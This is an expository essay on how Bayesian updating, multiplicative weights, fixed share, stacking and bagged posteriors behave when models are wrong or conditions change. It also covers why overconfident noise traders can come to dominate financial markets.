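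Easley and colleagues simulated the storm example for a million rounds, starting both investors with equal wealth. The Bayesian's rival used UCB ("upper confidence bound"), an algorithm that picks one option at a time and favours those that have paid well or that it has rarely tried. The Bayesian held half the wealth about half the time during the first 10,000 rounds, but its rival held almost all of it almost all the time during the last 500,000.

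The Bayesian lasted that long because its rival learned slowly. Against an investor that knew the odds, its share of the wealth would have fallen to a tenth, on average, after about 80 rounds. The contest was also uneven, because the UCB investor chose among 0.7, 0.9 and 0.3, which include the true value. When both investors had the same list with the true value on it, the Bayesian drove the UCB investor out.

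### Errors that average zero

A Bayesian can also fail when the true hypothesis is among those it considers, if its updates are slightly noisy. Suppose that in each round it is equally likely to overweight the new observation by a small fraction η and underweight its earlier evidence by the same fraction, or to do the reverse, so the errors average zero.

The two kinds of round don't cancel out, because their effects on the old evidence multiply. If η is 0.1, one round of each kind multiplies the old evidence by 0.9 × 1.1, which is 0.99. After many such rounds, the early evidence hardly counts. The investor's beliefs then depend mainly on recent rounds, so its weights keep shifting with chance results instead of settling on the right model. Its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and its share of wealth shrinks toward zero when it competes with any rival that converges on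 the truth.

Easley and colleagues state this result for any η above zero, but a very small error could take an extremely long time to cause harm. When η is 0.1, evidence typically loses half its effect in about 140 rounds. When η is 0.01, this takes about 14,000 rounds, which usually provide enough evidence to keep a wrong model's weight close to zero.

### Weight earned in an earlier world

So far the odds have stayed fixed. Now suppose that a Bayesian starts with equal weights on two models. The high model gives a hit a probability of 0.8, and the low model gives it 0.2. The true probability is 0.8 for 1,000 rounds and then drops permanently to 0.2.

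Each hit multiplies the ratio of the high model's weight to the low model's by four, and each miss divides it by four. While the high model is right, hits outnumber misses by 0.6 per round on average, so the logarithm of the ratio grows by 0.6 × ln 4, or 0.83, per round. After 1,000 rounds, the low model's weight is about 10⁻³⁶¹. (A program that stored the weights as ordinary double-precision numbers would round this to zero, and the low model could never recover.)

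After the change, the logarithm of the ratio falls by 0.83 per round, so the weights take about another 1,000 rounds to reverse. The longer the high model had been right, the longer it continues to dominate. During those rounds the Bayesian gives a probability of about 0.8 to something that happens one time in five, for a total loss of about 830 nats. The high model became mistaken and overconfident only because of the change, after it had already gained its weight.

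The regret bound from the Kelly market still holds here, but it only keeps the Bayesian's total loss within ln 2 of the better model's, and both models do badly over the whole 2,000 rounds. Easley and colleagues prove that with even a single change in the odds, the gap between a Bayesian's total loss and that of someone who knew when the change would come can be proportional to the total number of rounds. This can happen even if both the old and the new odds are on the Bayesian's list.

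Setting even a tiny minimum for each weight lets the weights adjust much faster. If no weight can fall below one in a million, the natural logarithm of the ratio between two weights can't exceed 13.8, and their order reverses in about 17 rounds instead of 1,000.

### Multiplicative weights and fixed share

Bayes' rule is the special case of multiplicative weights, or Hedge, with log loss and a learning rate of one. After each round, the aggregator multiplies each component's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is the learning rate, and rescales the weights to sum to one. *Cost-Sensitive Online Window Size Selection for Portfolio Management* (2026) describes higher rates as speeding up adaptation. In the storm example, however, changing the rate wouldn't make the turnover happen sooner, because a higher rate makes the high model's lead shrink faster after the change but also makes that lead proportionally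 larger beforehand.

In a stable world, multiplicative weights add little loss compared with the single best component. With log loss and a learning rate of one, the Kelly market's regret bound applies, which is ln N for N components that start with equal weights, as Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues (2016) note. If losses lie between zero and one, as they do when the aggregator counts wrong answers, a bound in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)* (2012) comes to ln N / η + ηT / 8, where η is the learning rate and T is the number of rounds. With ten components, 10,000 rounds and the best choice of η, the extra loss is at most about 107.

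Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, added a step that creates a floor. In the usual form of their fixed-share rule, every component gives up a fraction ω of its weight after each update, and the aggregator divides the proceeds equally among all N components:

new weight = (1 − ω) × updated weight + ω / N

No weight can then fall below ω / N. Setting ω to zero gives plain multiplicative weights, and setting it to one keeps the weights equal forever. (In Herbster and Warmuth's original version, each component's contribution goes only to the others, which amounts to a slightly different ω.)

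*Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (Koolen and de Rooij, 2008) gives a Bayesian justification of fixed share for log loss. Fixed share is what Bayes' rule prescribes for someone who thinks that, in each round, a new best component is picked at random with probability ω. It also limits the loss when the best component changes. In the storm example with ω at 0.001, the total loss over 2,000 rounds is at most 9.3 nats above that of a forecaster who switched models at exactly the right moment, compared with about 830 nats for the plain Bayesian.

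In a stable world with two models, this ω can add a loss of up to 0.0005 nats per round, or 0.5 over 1,000 rounds and 500 over a million. Because this loss keeps growing, an investor using fixed share vanishes in competition with a Bayesian that has the truth on its list. A smaller ω reduces the loss but slows recovery. The best guarantee comes from setting ω to the rate at which the best component changes, but nobody knows that rate in advance. Koolen and de Rooij describe a method by Volf and Willems that learns ω from the data. Over 2,000 rounds it adds a loss of at most about 5, but its computing time grows with the square of the number of rounds.

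A floor also preserves components that should be eliminated. In the storm example, two of the three models correctly gave a hit a probability of 0.6, while the extreme model gave it 0.001. If a floor holds the extreme model's weight at 1%, five misses in a row raise it to about half the total. Any given five rounds have about a 1% chance of being all misses, so this will keep happening. Without a floor, the extreme model's weight would soon be too small for five misses to restore it. Floors are even riskier with logarithmic pooling, where a tiny weight doesn't limit a component's influence.

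Another safeguard, due to Vladimir Vovk, targets overconfidence directly. Koolen and de Rooij present it as protection against a component that is usually the best but sometimes makes wild forecasts. The aggregator blends every forecast with a small amount of a uniform one, which for a yes-or-no question is 0.5. If the uniform forecast counts for 1%, a forecast of zero becomes 0.005. One wild miss then adds 5.3 nats of loss instead of an infinite amount, and the component keeps some of its weight. In a stable world without wild forecasts, the blending adds at most 0.01 nats of loss per round. However, it protects habitually overconfident components as well as those that lapse occasionally. A hit would cut the extreme storm model's weight relative to an accurate one by a factor of 100, compared with 600 without the blending.

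### A floor that shrinks over time

Easley and colleagues designed a regularised Bayesian update whose floor does less harm in a stable world. After updating in round t, the investor adds 1/t² to every model's weight and rescales. The addition is 0.01 in round 10 and one in a million in round 1,000. This is the floor that reduced the turnover to about 17 rounds.

Because 1/t² shrinks so quickly, the investor's additions to any one model total less than 1.65, and the loss they cause is limited too. With two models, the investor loses at most 2.3 nats from the additions, on top of the 0.7 that a plain Bayesian can lose. An investor using this rule survives even against a rival that knows the true odds, as long as those odds are on its list and don't change. If they change, its recovery time grows only with the logarithm of the time that has passed.

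The rules compare as follows for the storm example. Losses are in nats, relative to always using the high model while it is right.

| Rule | Rounds to turn over after a change at round 1,000 | After a change at round 1,000,000 | Largest loss in 1,000 stable rounds | In 1,000,000 stable rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bayesian | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Fixed share, ω = 0.001 | 9 | 9 | 1.2 | 500 |
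| Regularised update | 17 | 33 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

### Switching to a no-regret fallback

A floor can revive only models that are on the list. For a Bayesian investor whose list omits the true model, Easley and colleagues propose running a no-regret method in the background. The investor bets as a Bayesian and tracks how much better the background method would have done. If that lead passes a threshold, the investor switches to that method permanently. The threshold grows slightly faster than √t, so lucky streaks rarely trigger a switch.

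This does little harm when the list is right. An investor planning for T rounds has at most a 1/T chance of switching by mistake. If the investor never stakes less than 10% of its wealth on any state, the rule raises its expected regret by at most 2.3.

When the list is wrong, the protection comes very late. In the simulated market where storms hit 70% of the time and the Bayesian's closest model put the chance at 80%, the published formula would trigger the switch only after about 560,000 of the million rounds, even if the background method had known the odds from the start. The investor would by then be nearly 16,000 nats behind, which in a real market means ruin. The theorem still holds, because it guarantees only that regret per round goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. The rule makes more sense for a forecaster with no money at stake, who loses a modest 0.028 nats per round until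 the switch and can then forecast well.

### Changing leaders in real forecasts

Amer and Long (2026), in *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026*, tested these rules on disk failures at the storage company Backblaze. They combined 21 forecasters over 34 quarters, and nine different forecasters came first in at least one quarter. Plain Bayesian weights ended 3 nats behind the best single forecaster, and relying each quarter on whichever forecaster had the best record so far ended 58 behind. Fixed share ended 394 to 420 ahead, depending on ω. But weights that stayed equal throughout ended 402 ahead, so nearly all the gain came from keeping many forecasters in the mixture rather than from tracking the leader.

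The best single forecaster was also overconfident. Its 95% ranges contained the actual number of failures only 82% of the time. When Amer and Long kept separate weights for each type of drive, plain Bayesian weights raised this coverage to just 84%, while equal weights and fixed share (with ω at 0.25) both reached 91%. Weighting by past performance does little to correct an overconfident component when that component has the best record available.

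Tracking was more useful for British inflation, where conditions changed abruptly. In *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) used a variant of fixed share to combine three forecasts. One used only past inflation, another used general economic data, and the third used tens of thousands of individual shop prices a month. Before 2020, the forecast from past inflation was more accurate than the shop-price forecast at every horizon from one to 24 months, but after 2020 the shop-price forecast was more accurate at nearly every horizon.

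The combined forecast did about as well as the one from past inflation in the calm years, so keeping the weaker components did little harm. After 2020 the combined forecast did better at all 24 horizons. The weight on shop prices didn't peak until 2023. Some delay is unavoidable at the longer horizons, because a rule that adjusts to past errors has to wait two years before it can score a 24-month forecast.

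## Bayesian averaging when every model is wrong

A Bayesian investor whose list of models omits the truth loses its wealth to investors who forecast better. A statistician who averages models by Bayes' rule has no such competitors, so nothing outside the average limits the damage if nearly all the weight goes to a bad model. That model may get the weight because it is slightly less wrong than the others, or because it happened to fit the data better by chance.

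### One model takes all the weight

Bayesian model averaging is a common way to build an ensemble, a set of models that produce a joint forecast. The statistician updates each model's weight by Bayes' rule, using the model's marginal likelihood, which is the probability it gave to all the data so far. If a model has parameters to estimate, its marginal likelihood averages over their possible values. The joint forecast is the linear pool of the models' forecasts with these weights.

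Suppose storms hit 60% of the time, and the only two models give a hit a probability of 0.85 and 0.25. Their plain average, 0.55, is much closer to the true rate than either model. Under Bayesian averaging, each hit multiplies the ratio of the 0.85 model's weight to the 0.25 model's by 3.4, and each miss divides it by 5. Ten typical rounds contain six hits and four misses, so the ratio grows by a factor of about 2.5. Luck can easily outweigh this growth at first, and after 50 rounds the 0.25 model still has more weight about a third of the time. After 1,000 rounds, the 0.85 model has over 99% of the weight about 98% of the time.

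As with the Bayesian investor, the weight goes to the model with the lowest relative entropy to the truth. This is the 0.85 model, at 0.183 nats per round, compared with 0.274 for the 0.25 model. The plain average of the two has a relative entropy of only 0.005, about 1/36 of the 0.85 model's, but it isn't one of the models compared under Bayes' rule.

More data can therefore make the joint forecast worse. Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, gives an example with three overlapping circles, in which a point belongs to a class if it lies inside at least two of them. Each circle is a model that assigns only the points inside it to the class. An equal vote of the three models is always right. Bayesian averaging shifts weight towards the circle that fits slightly better than the other two, and its accuracy falls as the training set grows. Minka adds that even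 if two models had error rates of 20% and 19.99%, the second would eventually get all the weight.

### Dominance by luck

The 0.85 model was at least better than its rival. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, Yang and Zhu (2018) studied what happens when neither model is better. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin repeatedly, and two models with equal starting weights give heads a probability of 0.4 and 0.6. Each head multiplies the ratio of the 0.6 model's weight to the 0.4 model's by 1.5, and each tail divides it by 1.5. The natural logarithm of the ratio follows a random walk, moving up or down by 0.405 with equal probability at each toss.

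This walk has no drift towards zero, and its typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of tosses. A surplus of 12 heads or 12 tails gives one model over 99% of the weight, and after 10,000 tosses the typical surplus is around 100.

| Tosses | Chance that one model holds over 99% of the weight |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 73% |
| 10,000 | 91% |
| 100,000 | 97% |
| 1,000,000 | 99% |

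The data favour neither model, yet as more data accumulate, averaging more often gives one model nearly all the weight. Which model gets it is entirely a matter of luck. Huggins and Miller (2020) note in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors* that a model's weight may swing between almost zero and almost one forever.

Making one model slightly better solves the problem only slowly. If the models assign probabilities of 0.42 and 0.6, the 0.42 model is closer to the truth and will eventually get nearly all the weight. But Yang and Zhu calculate that after 1,000 tosses the 0.6 model has over 99% of the weight in 14.8% of datasets, and the chance of this stays above 1% until about 11,600 tosses. This happens only when the two models err in opposite directions. With models of 0.4 and 0.42, the weight moves to the better one without such reversals.

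### Evolutionary trees

Yang and Zhu were trying to explain why Bayesian analyses of DNA give suspiciously high probabilities to evolutionary trees. These analyses treat each possible tree as a rival model. The first one gave a tree for five species of great ape a probability of 0.9999, based on only 739 DNA sites. Since then, probabilities of 100% have become so common that biologists often report only the lower ones. Yet the same data can give near-certain support to conflicting trees under different assumptions about how DNA evolves.

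To test their explanation, Yang and Zhu simulated DNA from four species whose lineages all branched from a single point, so none of the three possible trees that pair up the species was better than the others. Some sites in the simulation changed faster than others, but the analysis assumed a single rate, so all three trees were equally wrong. One tree got over 99% of the weight in 8% of datasets with 1,000 sites, 45% with 10,000, 77% with 100,000 and 97% with ten million. Most biologists would want each tree to get a third of the weight.

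They then made one tree true, with a very short branch separating the two pairs of species. A wrong tree still got over 99% of the weight in 4% of datasets with 1,000 sites, 17% with 10,000, 10% with 100,000 and 0% with a million. A biologist with a moderately large dataset was therefore more likely to be confidently wrong than one with a small dataset.

Ties can also end in other ways. In what Yang and Zhu call the "good" case, the models overlap and the weights settle at a sensible value. If one model allows any probability of heads between 0.4 and 0.6 and another allows any value at all, a fair coin eventually gives the narrower model five sixths of the weight. In the "bad" case, the models end up making identical predictions, and the weight can land anywhere between zero and one. For example, one model might assume that an accurate balance reads too low, and the other that it reads too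 high. Both will estimate a bias near zero, so their relative weights hardly affect the forecast. The earlier coin and four-species examples are the "ugly" case, in which equally wrong models make different predictions and one of them ends up with all the weight.

### Small changes in the data

Published studies show similar instability. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (Oelrich, Ding and colleagues, 2020) re-examined a prominent comparison of nine versions of a macroeconomic model, in which one version had a probability of 0.99. In 1,000 datasets created by resampling the original data with replacement (bootstrapping), some version got a probability above 0.99 only 35% of the time, and the winners included five different versions. The economists who made the original comparison had continued their analysis with a version whose probability was 0.01.

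In a brain-imaging study, the model probabilities implied complete certainty about which of three regions first receives the sound of speech. When Oelrich and colleagues resampled the 25 subjects, some samples conclusively supported a different region.

They also worked out what makes the weights so unstable for a pair of linear regression models that assume the same amount of noise. The logarithm of the ratio of the two marginal likelihoods varies from dataset to dataset with a variance of

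r × d + r² × c / 2

Here r is the true noise variance divided by the assumed one, d is the squared distance between the two models' best predictions in units of the assumed variance, and c measures the flexibility that the models don't share. A log ratio of 4.6 turns equal weights into 99% and 1%. If r = 1, c = 0 and d = 21, a chance fluctuation of one standard deviation is already that large.

In this formula, if both models assume half the true noise variance, r and d both double, and so do the random swings in the log ratio. Models that understate the noise therefore tend to produce more extreme weights, even if they are all equally overconfident.

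### Stacking

Stacking chooses weights by the accuracy of the blend. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, recommend a version in which the statistician leaves out one observation at a time, fits every model to the rest, and records the probability that each model gives to the missing observation. The weights are those that maximise the average, over all observations, of

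ln(w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ)

Waxman, Llorente and Djurić (2025), in *Bayesian Ensembling*, show that Bayesian averaging in effect aims to maximise a different quantity, the average of

w₁ ln p₁ + w₂ ln p₂ + … + wₙ ln pₙ

This penalises each model separately, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel. It is also linear in the weights, so its maximum puts all the weight on one model unless models tie for best.

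In the storm example, the models have nothing to estimate, and the best blend is the one that matches the share of hits in the data. If that share is 60%, the weight w on the 0.85 model satisfies

0.85w + 0.25(1 − w) = 0.6

so w is about 0.58. The blend is then exactly right. The 0.25 model keeps 42% of the weight, although it is the worse of the two, because its error offsets the other's. A confident and badly mistaken component can keep some weight for the same reason. If the models gave a hit a probability of 0.7 and 0.001, stacking would leave the extreme model with a seventh of the weight, just enough to bring the blend down to 0.6.

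Stacking is also less sensitive to which models are on the list. Yao and colleagues drew data from a bell curve centred on 3.4 and offered eight models with the same shape, centred on the whole numbers from one to eight. Bayesian averaging put its weight on the model centred on three, while stacking chose a mixture that forecast better in all but very small samples. They then added extra copies of the model centred on four. Each copy added Bayesian weight and made the Bayesian average worse, but stacking hardly changed. A mistaken component can therefore gain Bayesian weight if someone adds near-duplicates of it.

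Stacking's main weakness is that it needs a fair amount of data. After only ten storm seasons, it would put all the weight on one model about 6% of the time. It would need about 100 seasons to beat the plain average, which is close to the truth here. *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions* (Vassend, 2026) proposes starting with weights that penalise models whose fit to past data most overstates their accuracy on new data, then balancing closeness to those weights against the accuracy of the blend. In Vassend's tests, this method did as well as stacking or better, especially with small samples.

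### Tempered and bootstrapped weights

Other remedies keep Bayes' rule but make it react less strongly to the data. A tempered posterior raises each likelihood to a power below one, which is equivalent to using the multiplicative-weights rule with log loss and that power as the learning rate. At a rate of 0.1, one of the two coin models would need a surplus of 114 heads or tails to reach 99%, instead of 12. But this only delays the problem, because the surplus is a random walk and reaches that size after about 100 times as many tosses.

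Tempering can also help when Bayes' rule fails to find the least wrong model. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) simulated data whose noise varied in size and fitted regression models that assumed constant noise. As the sample grew, the weight moved to worse and worse models with more and more variables. Grünwald and van Ommen proposed a learning rate to fix this.

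A bootstrapped or "bagged" posterior averages the model weights from many resampled datasets, typically about 100. Suppose 10,000 tosses of the fair coin produce 5,050 heads. The ordinary weight of the 0.6 model is then nearly 100%. Its bagged weight is about 84%, because about 84% of resampled datasets of the same size have more heads than tails. With resamples of only 1,000 tosses, the bagged weight is about 62%. Huggins and Miller prove that for two equally wrong models and a large dataset, the bagged weight is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and one if the resamples are full-sized, but approaches one half if the resamples are a suitably shrinking fraction of the data as the dataset grows. For a dataset of N observations, they suggest a default resample size of N^0.95, which is about 6,300 when N is 10,000.

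Resampling reduces the role of luck, but it can't create a blend that Bayes' rule wouldn't favour. In the storm example, the 0.85 model really is better than the 0.25 model, and nearly every large resample would show that.

| Method, after 10,000 rounds | Storms: weight on the 0.85 model | Fair coin: chance that one model holds over 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian averaging | over 99% | 91% |
| Tempered, rate of 0.1 | over 99% | 26% |
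| Bagged, full-sized resamples | over 99% | 2% |
| Stacking | about 58% | practically zero |

### The case for Bayesian averaging

Minka argues that these results come from misusing Bayesian averaging, not from a flaw in the method. It assumes that exactly one of the models generated all the data, and the weights express uncertainty about which one. That uncertainty should disappear as data accumulate. Yang and Zhu accept that the extreme weights might count as "user error", since the user left out the true model, but they still consider such sensitivity to the choice of models undesirable.

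If the true model is on the list, Bayesian averaging is hard to improve on, because its total loss stays within a constant of the true model's. The general guarantees for stacking with data that arrive one at a time allow a gap that grows with the number of rounds. But including the true model isn't always enough in practice. When Yao and colleagues simulated 15 regression models, one of them correct, Bayesian averaging failed to settle on the correct one even in large samples because of the parameters' prior distributions. Making a vague prior ten times wider hardly affects a model's forecasts, but it divides the model's weight by about ten.

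Minka's own remedy is to apply Bayes' rule to blends of models. For the storms, we could list 101 blends of the two models, with the weight on the 0.85 model running from 0% to 100% in steps of 1%. Bayes' rule would concentrate on the blends near 58%. By the regret bound from the Kelly market, its total loss would be at most 4.6 nats above that of the best blend on the list, whereas relying on the 0.85 model adds 0.18 nats of loss every round. But the number of possible blends grows very quickly with the number of models, so combining many models would need a more efficient method.

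### Neural networks and models written by AI

Waxman and colleagues found such methods in finance. Choosing stacking weights as data arrive is mathematically the same as choosing how to divide money among stocks. The probability each model gave the latest outcome takes the place of a stock's return. One algorithm, Soft-Bayes, moves the weights only part of the way to where Bayes' rule would put them. If the two storm models have equal weights and a storm hits, Bayes' rule raises the 0.85 model's weight to 77%, while Soft-Bayes with a learning rate of 0.1 raises it to 53%. With small enough steps, the weights stay close to the best blend instead of shifting entirely to one model.

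In a test with five neural networks that learned to recognise handwritten digits from different random starting points, Bayesian averaging concentrated its weight on a single network, while stacking kept a balanced mixture and predicted better. Stacking's advantage was smaller with 100 models of stock-market volatility. Two stacking algorithms had a median log score of 3.46, against 3.44 for Bayesian averaging, but Soft-Bayes scored only 3.31, perhaps because about 1,000 rounds were too few for it to learn good weights for so many models.

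When a forecaster doesn't know whether the list includes the true model, Waxman and colleagues suggest running both Bayesian averaging and stacking and weighting the two by Bayes' rule. With five networks, the total loss is then at most 2.3 nats higher than that of the best single network. If stacking's forecasts are clearly better, it gets nearly all the weight.

Language models can now write the candidate models. In *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a written description of a forecasting problem and had it generate 250 small statistical programs. The three tasks were to predict US counties' annual losses from hurricanes, floods and wildfires, using data from 20 counties. We have no reason to expect any of the programs to be true, yet Bayesian averaging put at least 99.8% of the weight on a single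 program in each task.

Stacking spread the weight over two or three programs, but its forecasts for ten further counties were about as accurate as those from Bayesian averaging. For hurricanes, stacking put 76% and 24% of the weight on two programs that had practically no Bayesian weight, yet the log scores were close, at −5.999 for stacking and −5.983 for Bayesian averaging. Ten counties are too few to show which weighting was better, but the results don't support the near-certainty of the Bayesian weights.

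## Noise traders who underestimate risk

In the Kelly market, accurate traders bet to make their wealth grow as fast as possible, so mistaken traders' wealth cannot grow faster. Most real investors are more cautious. *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) models cautious, accurate investors alongside others who misjudge risk. It shows that the mistaken investors can earn higher expected returns and come to dominate, meaning they eventually hold a high share of all wealth with probability close to one.

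The mistaken investors are noise traders. *Noise Traders* (Dow and Gorton, 2006) uses the term for anyone who trades for reasons other than information. In the 1991 model, these traders misestimate the variance of an asset's returns, which is the average squared distance of the returns from their mean. Volatility is the square root of the variance. The traders spend part of their wealth as they go, and their trades don't affect prices.

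### How risk affects growth

Suppose an asset gains 20% one year and loses 20% the next. Its average return is zero, but an investor who holds it for both years ends with 1.2 × 0.8, or 96%, of her money. She loses about 2% a year, which is half the variance of the returns (0.04). If she borrows to hold twice as much, she gains 40%, loses 40% and ends with 84%, a loss of about 8% a year. Doubling the holding doubles the expected gain but quadruples the loss from volatility.

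Let m be the asset's expected return above the safe interest rate, σ² its variance, and h the fraction of wealth that an investor keeps in it. The rest earns the safe rate, and h above one means borrowing at that rate. If she keeps h constant, her wealth grows faster than a safe account by

g = hm − h²σ²/2

This is the growth rate of the logarithm of wealth, and over a long enough period almost every investor who holds h gets close to it. *Optimal leverage from non-ergodicity* (2009) stresses that because of the squared term, growth rises with h only up to a point and then falls without limit. The peak is at

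h = m/σ²

This is the growth-optimal portfolio, the investment counterpart of the Kelly stake. *Leverage efficiency* (2011) credits the result to John Kelly in 1956 and Robert Merton in 1969.

If the excess return is 6% and the volatility 20%, the growth-optimal holding is 0.06/0.04, or 150% of wealth. An investor would have to borrow half as much as she owns, and her wealth would outgrow a safe account by 4.5 percentage points a year. *Optimal Diversification and Leverage in a Utility-Based Portfolio Allocation Approach* (2025) takes an 8% return, 15% volatility and a 2% safe rate as typical of the S&P 500 share index, which raises the growth-optimal holding to 267% of wealth. Even half that holding, a common rule among practitioners, requires borrowing.

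### The range of error that pays

Economists measure caution by a coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ. An investor with γ = 1 has logarithmic utility and chooses the growth-optimal portfolio. She would accept an even chance of doubling her wealth or losing anything up to half of it. With γ = 3, she would accept that bet only if the possible loss were below about 24%. An investor with risk aversion γ chooses

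h = m/(γσ²)

With γ = 3, an accurate investor therefore holds 50% in the risky asset, and his wealth grows 2.5 points a year faster than a safe account. Suppose a second investor is equally cautious but thinks the variance is a third of its true size. He holds three times as much, 150%, which is the growth-optimal portfolio because his error exactly offsets his caution. His wealth grows 4.5 points a year faster than the safe account.

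Growth falls off equally on both sides of 150%, so a holding of 250% gives the same 2.5 points as the accurate investor's 50%. An investor chooses 250% if he thinks the variance is a fifth of its true value. His wealth grows faster than the accurate investor's if he underestimates the variance by less than that, and more slowly if he underestimates it by more. If he thinks it is a sixth of its true value, he does no better than a safe account, and if he thinks it is a tenth, he falls behind the safe account by 20 points a year.

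An investor who underestimates the variance gains on an accurate one as long as the perceived variance is more than 1/(2γ − 1) of the true variance. The limit is a third for γ = 2, a fifth for γ = 3 and a ninth for γ = 5. If γ = 1, no error helps, because the accurate investor already holds the amount that maximizes growth. The advantage depends on how much the investor holds, not on which mistake led him to hold it. Kogan and colleagues reworked the fixed-price argument for a trader who is right about the variance but too optimistic about growth, and found that he also gains on an accurate trader until he holds 2γ − 1 times as much.

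### Spending the gains

These growth rates leave out spending. De Long and colleagues report that noise traders consume more than accurate investors and can still come to dominate. How much spending matters depends on the rule investors follow. Under the standard rule, which Merton derived for investors with constant relative risk aversion, an investor with γ above one spends more of his wealth each year if he thinks his investments are better. In the example, an investor spends an extra 1% of his wealth each year for every extra 50% he holds in the risky asset.

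| Perceived variance (truth = 1) | Holding of the risky asset | Growth above the safe rate, in points a year | The same, minus spending beyond the accurate investor's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1/2 | 100% | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 1/3 | 150% | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 1/4 | 200% | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 1/5 | 250% | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| 1/10 | 500% | −20.0 | −29.0 |

The investor who perceives a third of the true variance now loses his entire advantage. Underestimating variance is still profitable, but only if the perceived variance is more than 1/γ of the true variance. In this example, the most profitable underestimate adds half a percentage point a year.

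### How long dominance takes

The overconfident investor's advantage makes his dominance almost certain only in the very long run. Suppose he perceives a third of the variance, and that he and the accurate investor start with equal wealth and, as before, spend nothing. The logarithm of the ratio of his wealth to the accurate investor's rises by an average of 0.02 a year, with an annual standard deviation of about 0.2. After 25 years, he has a 69% chance of being the richer of the two. His chance of holding more than 90% of their joint wealth is 46% after 100 years, 93% after 400 and 99.8% after 1,000.

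Extra spending slows this further. The investor who perceives half the variance would need more than 2,000 years to have a 99% chance of being richer than the accurate one. Over a real investor's working life, luck matters far more than either advantage.

### Richer without being right

The accurate investor's wealth would also grow faster if she held 150%, but she is maximising her expected utility, not her wealth, and isn't willing to risk the larger losses. After ten years, an investor who holds 150% has about an 11% chance of having less than half of what a safe account would have given him, compared with about 0.1% for one who holds 50%.

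An investor with a risk aversion of 3 would find a holding of 50% as good as a safe account that paid 1.5 percentage points above the safe rate. He would find a holding of 150% as bad as an account that paid 4.5 points below the safe rate. The overconfident investor therefore gets richer but is worse off when his own risk aversion is taken into account.

He is also a bad forecaster. If yearly returns follow a bell curve and he estimates its variance at a third of the true value, his forecasts incur an average of 0.45 nats of extra log loss a year. That is nearly as bad as believing 0.95 when the true chance is 0.6, and a rich Kelly bettor who made that error soon lost his lead. The Kelly bettor's market let traders bet directly on each outcome. This investor can only choose how much of one asset to hold, so his belief that large swings are rare affects his wealth only through the size of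 his holding. His share of the wealth therefore reflects how much risk he took, not how well he forecasts.

### Lucky individuals and doomed groups

The 1991 model has many risky assets. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) explains that each asset's return combines a shock common to all assets with one of its own. Accurate investors can avoid the asset-specific risk by spreading their money, but noise traders underestimate it and take on too much. De Long and colleagues conceded that a randomly chosen type of noise trader will eventually lose its share of the wealth, but argued that a small, lucky fraction grows fast enough to increase noise traders' combined share.

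Blume and Easley reject this argument, which they call an instructive misuse of the law of large numbers. They replace the assets with coins, one for each trader, and let each trader divide a stake between heads and tails, with correct bets paying double. Suppose each coin lands heads with a probability of 0.6. An accurate trader with logarithmic utility puts 60% on heads, so each toss multiplies her stake by 1.2 or 0.8. A trader who believes the probability is 0.9 multiplies his by 1.8 or 0.2. (Both save the same fraction of their wealth, so spending doesn't affect the comparison.)

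| After ten tosses, from a stake of $1 | Accurate trader | Overconfident trader |
|---|---|---|
| Expected wealth | $1.48 | $4.41 |
| Wealth after six heads and four tails | $1.22 | $0.05 |

With infinitely many traders of each type, the overconfident group would have exactly its expected wealth and would pull further ahead at every toss because of the gains of ever fewer, luckier members. In any finite group, there eventually aren't any members lucky enough to sustain that lead. Each overconfident trader's wealth shrinks toward zero relative to each accurate trader's, so the group's share of total wealth does too. Blume and Easley conclude that a theory of real markets should fix the number of traders before letting time increase without limit.

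They are right about the long run, but it may take many tosses to arrive. With a thousand traders of each type, the overconfident group would typically stay ahead for about 60 tosses, and with a million, for about 150. Their objection also doesn't apply to the single-asset example, because each overconfident investor's own wealth typically grows faster there.

*Darwinian Adverse Selection* (2015) similarly argues that undiversified investors can survive as a group. In its model, a catastrophic loss removes an investor from the market. Accurate investors all hold the same diversified portfolio, which gives each the best chance of survival but means they survive or fail together. Undiversified investors fail more often, but some of them survive even the worst crash. This result also depends on an unlimited number of investors, since everyone in a small group could be unlucky at once.

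### Noise traders who move prices

In the models so far, noise traders earn more by taking on risk that already exists. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) showed that noise traders can also earn more from risk that they create. In this earlier model, two assets pay the same fixed dividend. People can create or redeem the safe asset at a price of one, but the supply of the other is fixed. Investors live for two periods, buying assets when young and selling them when old. Without noise traders, both assets would always have the same price.

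Each generation of noise traders misjudges the next price of the fixed-supply asset by a random amount. An accurate investor who sees that the asset is too cheap can't simply buy until the price is right, because the next generation might be even more pessimistic when she has to sell. This risk makes her buy less and lowers the average price. Noise traders who are optimistic on average hold more of the cheap asset and earn more of the reward for bearing its risk.

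Let b be their average overestimate of the next price, s the standard deviation of that error, n the fraction of investors who are noise traders, r the safe rate per period, and γ a coefficient of absolute risk aversion. If both types start with equal wealth, noise traders' expected return exceeds that of accurate investors by

b − (1 + r)²(b² + s²) / (2γns²)

The first term comes from noise traders holding more of the asset. The b² term reflects their optimism, which raises the price they pay. The s² in the numerator reflects their bad timing, since they buy most when other noise traders are buying. The s² in the denominator reflects the risk that keeps accurate investors from betting against them.

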